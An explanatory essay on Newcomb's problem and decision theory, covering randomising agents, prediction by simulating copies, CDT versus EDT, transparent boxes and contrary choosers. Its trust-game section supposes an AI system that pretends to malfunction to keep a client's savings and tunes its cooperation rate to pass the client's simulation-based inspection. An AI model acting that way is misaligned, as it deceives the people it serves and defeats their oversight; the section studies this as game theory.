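For such cases, Neal suggests the weaker condition that nothing the agent knows, including any decision to randomise, should change the overall probability that the prediction will be correct. The agent in the example satisfies this condition.

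Overall probability of a correct prediction = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The weaker condition is easier to meet, but it doesn't guarantee that EDT and CDT will disagree about which act to choose. EDT requires the probability of finding the million given each act, and the overall figure doesn't supply that. The disagreement returns if the agent is choosing between lotteries instead of acts. Deciding on a 0.8 chance of one-boxing is good evidence that the box is full, and gives an average of $1,000,200. Deciding on a 0.2 chance gives an average of $800. Under EDT, the agent should therefore choose the first lottery, then abandon it and take both boxes. Only an agent who could bind themselves to the result, perhaps by letting a machine pick up the boxes, could carry out the lottery they chose.

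Much the same is true if the predictor takes a sample. An agent who knows that their p is 0.8 should think there is an 80% chance the box is full, whichever way their coin lands. The prediction is then 80% likely to be right if they one-box and 20% likely if they two-box, or 68% likely overall. The original condition holds only for p = 0.5, where the accuracy is too low for the two theories to conflict. Even the weaker condition fails if some agents are more decided than others, since the overall accuracy for someone with p = 0.9 is 82%. A predictor who foresees how the coin will land avoids these problems, because its prediction is right whatever the agent knows about the odds.

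### Games in which one player can simulate the other

In Newcomb's problem the predictor follows a fixed rule and has nothing to gain or lose. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games in which the predictor is also a player, and can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other player and learn exactly what that player will do, including the result of any randomising. The simulated player either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it.

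Their main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and Bobble keeps the whole $150,000. The table shows Alice's and Bobble's gains in thousands of dollars.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
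|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bobble | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice walks out | Alice 0, Bobble 0 | Alice 0, Bobble 0 |

In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own policy. Without simulation, Bobble is likely to defect in every equilibrium of this game, so Alice walks out and neither player gains anything.

Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, Bobble, and then trust it only if it is going to cooperate. She can't do this every time, because if Bobble always cooperated, she would be tempted to save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then be tempted to defect. Both of them therefore randomise in the new equilibrium.

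- Bobble defects with probability 0.07. Simulating then saves Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, exactly what it costs, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Defecting then earns Bobble an average of 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble would defect only 1% of the time.

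Kovařík and colleagues prove that this improvement is fairly general. Suppose both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to one action. Then, apart from some cases involving ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as running it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

The proof relies on the simulation revealing how the AI's coin will land. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the simulator learn only the odds. In its rock-paper-scissors example, Bob sends a robot to play against Alice. If the robot picks each move with probability 1/3, learning the odds doesn't help Alice, but learning the actual move lets her win every time. If Bob instead chooses at random between a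 robot that only plays rock, one that only plays paper and one that only plays scissors, both kinds of simulation reveal the move, because the randomising is over before Alice runs the simulation. In the same way, an agent who tossed a coin yesterday to decide how many boxes to take, and will stick to the result, is predictable today.

In the basic trust game, learning only the odds of cooperation doesn't help. With the figures above, Alice would trust an AI that cooperated 99% of the time, since she would still expect to gain $23,750. Knowing this, Bobble can lower the rate to 80%, where her expected gain from trusting it is zero.

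Alice's expected gain at 80% = 0.8 × 25,000 − 0.2 × 100,000 = 0

An AI that cooperates 80% of the time therefore passes Alice's inspection but leaves her no money to cover its cost. She stops simulating, so Bobble has no reason to cooperate, and she walks out as before. Bobble's trick also works against a predictor who fills the opaque box whenever p is at least 0.5. The agent lowers p to 0.5 and still finds the million. Unlike Alice, Newcomb's predictor doesn't care about the money, so it tolerates this.

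Kovařík and colleagues show that learning the odds can help if Alice has more options. Suppose she can also trust Bobble partially, for a smaller profit and a smaller possible loss. Bobble prefers full trust, so it has to keep its AI reliable enough for her to choose that over partial trust. At that level of reliability, trusting the AI earns her enough more than walking out that she can pay for the simulation. But there is unlikely to be a simple test for when this kind of simulation helps, because deciding whether it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard in general. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large game.

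Even accurate simulation can hurt the simulator in some games, including when it is free and voluntary. The simulated player can safely make a demand that would otherwise be too risky, knowing that the simulator will see it and give way. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, accurate simulation can only favour the simulator.

Simulation can also hurt both players. In one example from the 2023 paper, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would protect their share with a four-letter password. A partner who could simulate that person would learn the password and steal the money, so the business never starts. If the partner can learn only the odds of each password, a randomly generated one is safe. The 2024 paper uses this idea to construct a game in which both players can do better if one can learn the odds of the other's actions, but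 not if one can learn the exact action.

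## Prediction by running a copy of the agent

A predictor that works by simulation scans the agent, runs a copy, fills the opaque box according to the copy's choice, and then lets the original choose. If the predictor can copy a human being accurately enough, which may be impossible, the deliberation happens twice, first in the computer and later in the real room. Someone thinking about the boxes might be the original, who chooses after the predictor has filled the opaque box, or the copy, whose choice determines what the predictor puts in it.

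In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post from November 2005, Aaronson imagines a reader who tries to prove that they are the original rather than the copy by pinching themselves. He replies that the copy does exactly the same. He concludes that the agent should take one box, and that this doesn't require the future to affect the past.

Neal made the same argument in his 2006 paper. He mentions that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper of his on the idea twenty years earlier, and that a blogger called Count Iblis had the idea independently in December 2005. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed prediction by replica without noticing that the agent might be the replica.

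### Why a perfect copy cannot tell that it is one

Constructor Theory's short essay on the paradox replaces the person with an automaton and the money with puppies. The automaton is programmed to get as many puppies as possible. It can open box A alone or both A and B. Box B always contains one puppy. The predictor puts three puppies in box A if its copy of the automaton opened only A, and one if the copy opened both.

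| | Copy opened only A | Copy opened both |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton opens only A | 3 puppies | 1 puppy |
| Automaton opens both | 4 puppies | 2 puppies |

A perfect copy runs the same program as the original and receives the same inputs. Both know that the predictor uses a copy, but neither can tell which one it is, because that would require their inputs to differ. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, makes the similar point that a simulation is no use for prediction if the agent knows whether it is in one. An automaton that knew whether it was the copy could open only A as the copy and both boxes as the original, and collect four puppies.

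The essay then argues that the copy must allow for the possibility that nobody has filled the boxes yet, so it opens only A, and the original, reasoning identically, does the same. This argument is slightly incomplete, because the automaton must also allow for the possibility that it is the original. Opening only A gives the original two more puppies if the automaton is the copy, but one fewer if it is the original. At even odds, opening only A is better by half a puppy on average, but it would be worse if the chance of being the copy were below one in three.

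### How CDT comes to recommend one box

Neal does the same calculation for the usual sums of money. The table shows what the original receives, depending on who is deliberating and what their counterpart does.

| Situation | Take one box | Take both boxes | Difference made by taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are the original, and the copy took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| You are the original, and the copy took both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
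| You are the copy, and the original will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | +$1,000,000 |
| You are the copy, and the original will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every case, so the dominance argument fails and an agent using CDT has to weigh the cases by their probabilities. If the agent can't tell the two deliberations apart, Neal assigns a probability of 1/2 to being in each.

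CDT gain from one-boxing = 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is better whenever the probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the agent doesn't need exactly even odds. They also don't need to know what their counterpart does, because this makes no difference to the gain from one-boxing.

The program version of Newcomb's problem, in which `world()` calls `agent()` twice, gives the same result. Changing only the second call from "both" to "one box" loses $1,000, and changing only the first gains $1,000,000. An agent that doesn't know which call it is in should average the two effects.

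In the discussion of an online post called *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a critic objected that this is backward causation under another name, because the predictor acts on the decision before the agent makes it. The reply was that the agent may be the copy, and so may be acting before the predictor does. This seems right, because the copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty by ordinary forward causation. The original's choice still has no effect on the opaque box, which is why the calculation includes a loss of $1,000.

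Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that under the simulation argument the agent influences either the prediction or the final choice, but never both. This differs from FDT, in which the agent chooses as if its decision settles both the copy's choice and the original's.

### Why EDT reports a larger gain

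EDT also recommends one-boxing here, but by a different margin. Let R be the probability that the copy and the original make the same choice. Neal's values simplify to the following.

EDT value of one-boxing = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

EDT value of two-boxing = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

EDT gain from one-boxing = R × 999,000

When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT gain. Neal explains that CDT measures the effect of only one decision, but the copy and the original each make one. If both take one box instead of two, the total benefit is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. EDT includes most of that benefit in one calculation, because one-boxing is good evidence that the counterpart one-boxes too.

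That evidence becomes weaker as R falls. With R = 0.9, the EDT gain is $899,100. With R = 0.5, the agent's choice gives no evidence about the counterpart's, and the EDT gain is $499,500, the same as under CDT. EDT still recommends one box at that accuracy, whereas in the standard problem it does so only when R is above 0.5005. The recommendations differ because here an agent who might be the copy can cause the predictor to fill the box, whatever the original does later.

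Both theories recommend one-boxing in this version of the problem, so it can't show which of them is right. Neal still thinks it weakens the case for EDT. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and if such accuracy requires simulation, as he believes, CDT also recommends one-boxing in exactly those cases. But Neal also expects some people to one-box when the predictor only sorts people into groups. Their reason can't be that they might be copies, so his argument explains only part of the appeal of one-boxing.

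The simulation argument also weakens the claim that a friend who can see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes. Neal replies that if the agent is the copy, there may be no friend, and that a friend who is present and understands the situation would recommend taking one box. The second claim is plausible if the predictor has copied the friend too, because the friend then can't tell whether the money they see is real. But a friend who knew they were looking at the real box would still recommend taking both.

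### If the copy is not conscious

Neal assumes functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person thinks and feels as the person does. Someone who rejects functionalism might call the simulation a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no experiences. They know they have experiences, so they can conclude they are the original. Neal thinks they should then treat the simulation like a prediction based on categories, and he would recommend taking both boxes.

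Agents who took both boxes because they were conscious, and so concluded that they were the original, would not get rich. A zombie copy would go through the same steps, declare itself conscious, conclude that it was the original and take both boxes. The predictor would then leave the opaque box empty. A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) could still say that the original was right to take the extra $1,000, as in the standard problem.

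An agent would also have to be very confident that the copy was a zombie. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that such copies are conscious and, if they are, a 50% chance of being the copy. The agent's overall chance of being the copy is then 2.5%, 25 times the threshold for one-boxing. On this way of dividing the probabilities, the agent should take both boxes only if more than 99.8% sure that the copy has no experiences.

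The automaton version does not mention consciousness. The automaton's inputs contain nothing that distinguishes one run from the other, whether or not it has experiences. But an automaton without experiences might lack information about which run it is in without being uncertain about its identity in the sense that a person could be.

Even if copies are conscious, they are hard to count. Neal asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, would produce two conscious beings. Anyone who thinks identical runs produce only one being can't get even odds by counting beings.

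### If the copy does not care about the original's money

The predictor will presumably switch the copy off soon after it chooses, so the copy can't spend any money and, if it cares only about itself, has no stake in the outcome. Neal accepts that a selfish agent should decide as though they were the original, since their choice makes no difference to them if they are the copy. CDT then recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one, as usual.

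Neal considers this attitude bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are almost identical to the original's and the copy is never sure that it isn't the original. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about others who closely resemble them, would apparently have no reason to care about their own future self.

An egoist could reply that the original will not grow out of the copy the way a future self grows out of a present one. Two people who woke up with the same memories might soon become rivals, especially if only one could keep the house. Neal's 2006 paper avoids this problem by supposing that the agent always meant to give the money to charity. The copy and the original then want the same thing, even if they have no sympathy for each other. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson likewise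 describes them as "tethered together" by common interests.

The copy needs only a little sympathy for the original. Suppose it values a dollar for the original at a fraction s of what the original would.

CDT gain from one-boxing = 0.5 × s × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000

This is positive whenever s is above 0.001. An agent who would care a hundredth as much about the money if it were the copy still gains $4,500 by one-boxing.

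Other attitudes are harder to accommodate. An agent might enjoy the simulated money while the simulation lasted, or care more about staying alive than about making the original rich. If choosing would end the simulation, such an agent would have a reason to delay choosing as long as possible. The original would reason the same way and might also delay for days. The usual statement of the problem avoids these complications by assuming that the agent cares only about the money paid at the end.

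### If the predictor has misled the copy

The predictor normally tells the agent that it has already filled the boxes. If it predicts by running a copy of the agent, it must tell the copy this too, because a copy with different information might choose differently. But the statement is false when the copy hears it, because the predictor fills the boxes only after seeing what the copy chooses.

An agent who fully trusts the statement can infer that they are the original, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. But the copy hears and trusts the same statement, so it wrongly concludes that it is the original and takes both boxes too, and the original finds only $1,000. An agent who knows how the predictor works shouldn't reason like this, since they know that the copy also hears the statement. If they are certain that the predictor never lies, they should doubt that it ran a copy that heard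 the statement.

A more careful statement would solve this. The predictor could say, "Either you are the copy, and I will fill the box according to your choice, or you are the original, and I have already filled it." This is true for both, and the calculation still gives $499,500. But it changes the problem, because in the usual version the agent knows that they choose after the predictor fills the boxes. Neal acknowledges that some people will therefore not count the simulation case as a Newcomb problem. He replies that if they are right, there can be no Newcomb problem with near-perfect predictions.

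One of Aaronson's readers suggested that an agent who might be in a simulation should stop believing in commitments, because whoever runs the simulation could wait for the agent's choice before deciding what the boxes contain. Aaronson replied that the copy is trying to maximise the real-world agent's earnings, and that real-world boxes obey ordinary physical laws.

It is also possible that only the simulation exists, with no original agent and no money. Neal sets this possibility aside, though he says it would be a serious worry in practice. It wouldn't reverse CDT's recommendation, because both choices are worth nothing if there is no original, and so only the cases with an original affect the comparison.

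### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

So far the agent has known that there is exactly one copy. Cooper and colleagues consider a less accurate predictor that doesn't always run one. It tosses a fair coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it runs a copy and follows the copy's choice. If the agent always makes the same choice, the prediction is right half the time after heads and always after tails, so it is 75% accurate overall. Ex ante, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

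An agent facing the boxes could be the original after heads, the original after tails or the copy after tails. The probability of each depends on the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which is disputed. In that problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. When she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

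Supporters of "halfing" say 1/2, because Beauty knew she would wake at least once whatever happened and so has learnt nothing about the coin. Those who favour "thirding" say 1/3, because only a third of awakenings follow heads over many repetitions of the experiment. With the 75% predictor, the two rules give the following results.

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the original after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
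| Probability of being the original after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probability of being the copy | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| CDT gain from one-boxing, per decision | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| CDT gain multiplied by 1.5 decisions | $373,875 | $499,000 |

The last row accounts for the average of 1.5 decisions per game, one after heads and two after tails. Only thirding then gives the ex ante gain of $499,000. Halfing gives too small a figure because it treats the agent as the copy in a quarter of decisions, when copies make a third of them.

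Both rules recommend one-boxing here, but their recommendations can differ if the stakes are different. If the transparent box contains $400,000, then ex ante, one-boxing is still worth $750,000 and two-boxing is now worth $650,000.

CDT gain with halfing = 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 400,000 = −$50,000

CDT gain with thirding = 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000 = $66,667

An agent who combines CDT with halfing takes both boxes and earns $100,000 less on average than one who combines it with thirding.

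This doesn't prove that thirding is correct, since a halfer could say that beliefs should follow the evidence even when other beliefs would pay better. But other arguments for thirding do not involve Newcomb's problem. Neal describes a bet offered to Beauty at every awakening, in which she wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If she thinks that heads has a probability of 1/2, she expects to lose money on each bet. But accepting them all would earn her $4 after tails and cost her $3 after heads, an average profit of 50 cents.

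A predictor can also be 75% accurate without raising this dispute. Suppose it always runs one copy, but a quarter of the time a careless assistant fills the box when it should be empty, or leaves it empty when it should be full. There are then always two decisions, so halfers and thirders agree that the chance of being the copy is 1/2. If the agent is the copy, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, which is worth $500,000 in expectation.

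CDT gain per decision = 0.5 × 500,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $249,500

Two decisions again give $499,000. The chance of being the copy and the effect of the copy's choice are both different, but the differences cancel out.

### Which kinds of dependence copies can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends beyond Newcomb's problem, since other people and machines may respond to an agent's policy in complicated ways. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability F(p). Cooper and colleagues look for a set of imaginary copies that would produce the same F(p), so that they can combine CDT with thirding as before.

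If the predictor runs a fixed number of copies and acts on their choices, F(p) is a sum of terms such as p²(1 − p), the chance that two particular copies one-box and a third doesn't. Cooper and colleagues prove that copies can exactly reproduce a dependence if and only if the probabilities of filling the box and of leaving it empty can both be written as such sums with no negative coefficients. The 75% predictor meets this condition because it fills the box with probability 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p).

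By contrast, no fixed number of copies can reproduce F(p) = 4p(1 − p). A predictor that follows this function must always fill the box for agents who toss a fair coin and never fill it for agents who always make the same choice. But copies that toss fair coins will sometimes all two-box by chance, and the predictor then can't distinguish them from copies that always two-box.

Whenever copies of the agent can reproduce the dependence, the policy that is best ex ante is ratifiable for an agent who combines CDT with thirding, but worse policies may be ratifiable too.

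Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, then makes her decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had run three copies of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and done the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea therefore thinks she has a 1/7 chance of being the original and a 6/7 chance of being one of six copies. Her three ratifiable policies are to defect for certain, to cooperate with probability 0.36, and to cooperate with probability 0.88. The third is the best policy available and the second is the worst, but CDT with thirding permits both.

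Two further results cover cases where an exact model is impossible.

- If F is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, a large enough number of copies can reproduce it as closely as desired. The best policies in these approximate problems approach the best policies in the real one.
- If F is also differentiable, meaning that its graph has a definite slope everywhere, copies can reproduce the effect of small departures from whatever policy the agent expects to follow. This is enough to make the best ex ante policy ratifiable, though the number of imaginary copies may have to change with the policy.

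The approach can fail if F has a sudden jump. In the example Cooper and colleagues use to prove this, a predictor gives the agent a bottle of wine. The predictor has poisoned the wine if there was any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose an agent expects to follow that policy and wonders whether to drink after all. If they are the one holding the bottle, the wine is safe, and drinking would gain them 1. If they are somehow part of the prediction, their choice makes no difference, because the person with the bottle won't drink in any case. CDT therefore recommends drinking, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

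The proof applies to many rules for self-location. It assumes that agents give some probability to being any exact copy of themselves that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. It also assumes that an agent who might be such a copy treats their choice as making the copy more likely to choose the same way. Running copies can't reproduce this predictor's behaviour, because no finite number of copies is enough to distinguish a tiny chance of drinking from none.

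Cooper and colleagues assume that the agent can randomise, which a deterministic agent cannot do. This assumption matters in their game with two boxes for sale, where the predictor puts $3 in any box that the copy didn't buy. An agent who expects to buy the left box would rather buy the right one, and vice versa. An agent who expects to buy neither would rather buy one, since each is then worth more on average than it costs. A deterministic agent therefore has no ratifiable policy in this game. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem with a single copy, because one-boxing has the same advantage whatever the agent expects to do.

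An agent may not always be entitled to believe that she might be the copy. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who think alike but wear shoes of different colours. Each twin can see which one she is, so she has no ordinary reason to think that she might be the other, and CDT recommends defecting. For cooperation to be ratifiable, she would have to give some probability to being the other twin, even though she can see that she isn't wearing that twin's shoes. Cooper and colleagues allow such beliefs because they want to know which beliefs would justify good policies. Someone who wants their beliefs to fit what they can see will accept the argument only for copies that are indistinguishable from the original.

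### Three copies and a majority vote

Neal considers a predictor that runs three copies of the agent and predicts the choice that most of them make. If the copies were deterministic, they would all choose the same thing, and running three would be no better than running one. Neal therefore supposes that the original and the three copies randomise independently, each one-boxing with probability p. Let q be the probability that at least two copies one-box.

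q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

Average payoff = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

One-boxing for certain gives $1,000,000. Taking both boxes with a tiny probability does slightly better. The original sometimes collects the extra $1,000, but the opaque box is empty only if at least two of the three copies take both boxes, which is far less likely. The best policy is to one-box with probability p = 0.99983, taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This earns nearly 17 cents on average from the transparent box and loses about 8 cents from the opaque one, so the average payoff is $1,000,000.08.

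Neal shows that the agent would choose the same policy while deliberating. The agent has a 1/4 chance of being the original, for whom one-boxing costs $1,000, and a 3/4 chance of being one of the copies. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

Gain from one-boxing = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000

The gain is zero at p = 0.99983, so the agent is then content to let chance decide. The policy is also stable. If p were slightly higher, the gain would be negative and the agent would want to lower p, and if p were slightly lower, the agent would want to raise it.

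With three copies, taking both boxes is also a stable policy, though a much worse one. If the agent expects everyone to take both boxes, p is 0 because one copy's choice can't change the majority. The gain from one-boxing is then −$250, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, and the original leaves with $1,000. With a single copy, by contrast, CDT recommended one-boxing whatever the agent expected the other to do.

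Neal thinks some arguments for one-boxing assume that the copies and the original are one person who must always make the same choice, and he uses the eight cents to challenge that assumption. Aaronson's 2005 post comes close to making it when it says that a perfect simulation of a person is that person. If all four had to choose alike, the only possible payoffs would be $1,000,000 and $1,000, and randomising could never help. The extra money comes from the rare games in which the original takes both boxes while most of the copies take one.

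The example shows that agents with the same policy can make different choices. Someone who regards the four as one person could accept this and still say that the person chooses the policy, which is 0.99983 for all of them. Perfect copies of a deterministic agent always make the same choice, so the distinction between sharing a policy and sharing a choice disappears. The most such an agent can win from this predictor is $1,000,000.

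## Agents that work out the prediction before choosing

A physical, copyable, deterministic agent can still defeat every attempt to predict it by finding out the prediction before it chooses and then doing the opposite.

### Transparent boxes

An agent can learn the prediction most easily by looking in the boxes. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if it predicts one-boxing and leaves it empty if it predicts two-boxing. The agent can then infer the prediction from the contents and respond to it. A prediction is consistent if the agent, seeing the resulting contents, makes the predicted choice. The table shows the consistent predictions for each of the four policies a deterministic agent could have.

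| Choice if the large box is full | Choice if it is empty | Consistent predictions | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 if the prediction is consistent |
| Both | Both | Two-boxing | $1,000 if the prediction is consistent |
| One box | Both | One-boxing and two-boxing | $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on the prediction |
| Both | One box | None | $1,001,000 or $0, and the prediction is wrong |

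A program that takes both boxes when the large one is full, and only the large one when it is empty, needs a couple of lines of code, and anyone can copy it. To predict its choice by running a copy, the predictor has to show the copy either a full large box or an empty one. If the copy sees a full box, it takes both, so the predictor leaves the real large box empty, and the original takes only that box. If the copy sees an empty box, it takes only that box, so the predictor fills the real large box, and the original takes both. The predictor is wrong in both cases, even though it knows everything about the agent.

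By contrast, an agent that takes only the opaque box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, makes every prediction come true. The predictor could toss a coin and still have a perfect record with such agents, so the record would be no evidence of skill. The predictor would also decide how much the agent gets.

Neal considers transparent versions "not entirely coherent" because of these policies. He adds that in these versions the prediction helps cause the choice, unlike in the standard problem.

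Banning agents whose policies falsify every prediction is one way to restore coherence. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, prefer Drescher's version, in which the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. Every deterministic agent has a definite response to seeing it full. An agent that takes both boxes only when the large one is full will find it empty and receive nothing, but it won't have falsified the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues propose a general rule for constructing such problems, that a prediction should depend on the agent's policy and not on the act it performs after seeing the prediction.

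The rule removes the contradiction, but knowing the prediction can still cost an agent money. Once the agent sees what is in the large box, their choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so EDT, like CDT, then recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take both boxes whatever they see average $11,000, while agents who leave the $1,000 behind only when the large box is full average $990,010. If the large box were closed, an agent following EDT would take only that box and average $990,000, so seeing inside costs that agent $979,000 on average. An agent following CDT loses nothing because they would take both boxes either way.

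### An agent with a scanner

Closing the box doesn't help if the agent can work out the prediction another way. In his 2009 post, cousin_it considered a predictor that scans the agent's brain and calculates the choice without simulating the agent, perhaps from a pattern in the brainwaves. The agent could build an identical scanner, use it on themselves before choosing, and then do the opposite of what it shows. He concluded that such a predictor is impossible, as part of his wider argument that the paradox disappears once someone specifies how the predictor works. The scanner argument requires a scanner that can reach its answer without running the agent's whole deliberation, because that deliberation now includes using a scanner.

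The scanner is not much use for making money. If it shows that the predictor expected one-boxing, the agent can gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. If it shows that the predictor expected two-boxing, the agent can prove the predictor wrong only by taking just the empty box. Someone who cared only about money would take both boxes whatever the scanner showed, and that is easy to predict. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments on cousin_it's post, arguing that people want to work out the prediction only so that they can then take both boxes, and that the predictor knows this.

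Another commenter planned to train a program on half of the predictor's past cases and test it on the other half. If the program proved accurate and indicated that the predictor would expect one-boxing, the commenter would take both boxes. Otherwise, the commenter would take one. A reader replied that the plan would be worth the effort only for much more than $1,000.

Some readers objected that the agent has no scanner. A predictor that would go wrong only if someone used a second scanner is as good as perfect in a world where nobody can build one. cousin_it answered that our not knowing how to build one makes no difference, because a scanner that could be duplicated in principle would still lead to a contradiction. This seems too strong. If someone did build a second scanner and then did the opposite of what it predicted, the first would be wrong on that occasion. It could still be reliable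 otherwise, just as a wall thermometer can be reliable even though it would misread if somebody held a match under it.

The predictor might also refuse to play with anyone who would take both boxes exactly when it expected them to take one. cousin_it objected that this forbids agents from thinking certain thoughts. He also thought that everyone would fail the test, since even a little introspection tells a person something about what the predictor has found. But a slight hint about the prediction wouldn't change most people's choice. A convinced one-boxer who suspects that the predictor has identified them as one will still take one box. The predictor would also be excluding people for how they would choose, whatever their reasons. Its record would then cover only the people it had agreed to play with, which includes any agent standing in front of the boxes.

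A more technical argument is that no program can correctly predict every agent. For any predicting program, a programmer can write an agent that runs it on the agent's own code and does the opposite of what it forecasts. Yudkowsky replied that Rice's theorem, which limits how programs can be analysed, rules out a method that works for all possible computations but doesn't stop anyone from predicting human beings. The contrary agent is also a problem only for the predictor it was written to run, and a different predictor might forecast its choice correctly.

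### Why mutual simulation never finishes

A predictor that runs the agent's whole program has a different problem if the agent also runs the predictor's, as the following program shows.

```
def agent():
    if predictor() == "one box":
        return "both"
    return "one box"

def predictor():
    return agent()
```

Calling `agent()` calls `predictor()`, which calls `agent()` again, and so on, so neither function ever returns. This would happen even if the agent did whatever the predictor forecast instead of the opposite. Either forecast would then be correct, but each function would still need the other's output before it could return.

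A faster computer doesn't help. If the agent and the predictor each run the other completely and then take at least one step of their own, each must take more steps than the other, which is impossible.

Agent's steps ≥ predictor's steps + 1

Predictor's steps ≥ agent's steps + 1

No finite numbers satisfy both. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* draws a related conclusion, that every universal predictor is too slow for certain tasks, including predicting its own actions.

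Slimepriestess (2022), in *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, imagines an agent called Marion who predicts exactly as well as the predictor does. Marion takes both boxes if she predicts that the opaque box is full, and only the opaque box if she predicts that it is empty. Either choice would make the predictor do the opposite of what she predicted, so neither of them can settle on an answer. Slimepriestess therefore adds a rule that Marion takes only the opaque box if her reasoning would otherwise never end. The predictor can foresee this and fills the box.

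A commenter pointed out that no general method can tell an endless calculation from a very long one (the halting problem). Marion could instead set a time limit and take one box if she had no answer after, say, an hour. To foresee this by running a copy of her, the predictor would need enough computing power to get through her hour of calculation before the real Marion chose.

Searching for proofs can avoid the endless regress, but it doesn't necessarily help Marion. Another commenter suggested a version in which she takes both boxes only if she finds a proof that the opaque box is full, and the predictor fills it only if it finds a proof that she will take one box. Suppose both use the same axioms and can search as long as they like. To prove that Marion will take one box, the predictor has to prove that she will never find a proof that the box is full. Inconsistent axioms prove everything,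 including that the box is full, so proving that she will never find such a proof would also prove that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. The predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves the box empty. Marion finds no proof that it is full, takes it alone and gets nothing.

### Scriven's contrary chooser

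Philosophers were arguing about a similar case before Newcomb's problem appeared in print. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes someone whose overriding aim is to avoid being predicted. This person could toss a coin, but with two options the predictor would still be right half the time. A better strategy, which works even if the forecast is kept secret, is to collect the information the predictor has, work out the prediction from it, and do something else.

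Scriven's proof assumes that the agent knows what information the predictor is using and has time to work out its consequences. Suppose this information implied that the agent would take one box. The agent would reach the same conclusion and take both. So the information must either imply something false or imply nothing about what the agent will choose. Giving the predictor more information doesn't help if the agent gets it too. Scriven compares this to Gödel's theorem, since strengthening a system of axioms lets it prove more but always leaves something it can't prove.

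He thought the choice could still be explained afterwards by exact laws, even though nobody could have predicted it, so he did not conclude that it has no cause. He thought the same was true of computers, because it is easy to program one to be contrary. He concluded that determinism doesn't imply that everything is predictable.

A bystander who knew the forecast, and knew that the agent would defy it, might still predict the choice. If the agent had 20 options, the bystander could rule out only one, but if the agent had two, ruling out one would identify the choice. Scriven replied that the agent could defy the bystander's prediction too, but he admitted that an agent with n options can falsify the forecasts of at most n − 1 predictors. An agent choosing between one box and two can therefore be sure of defying only one predictor at a time.

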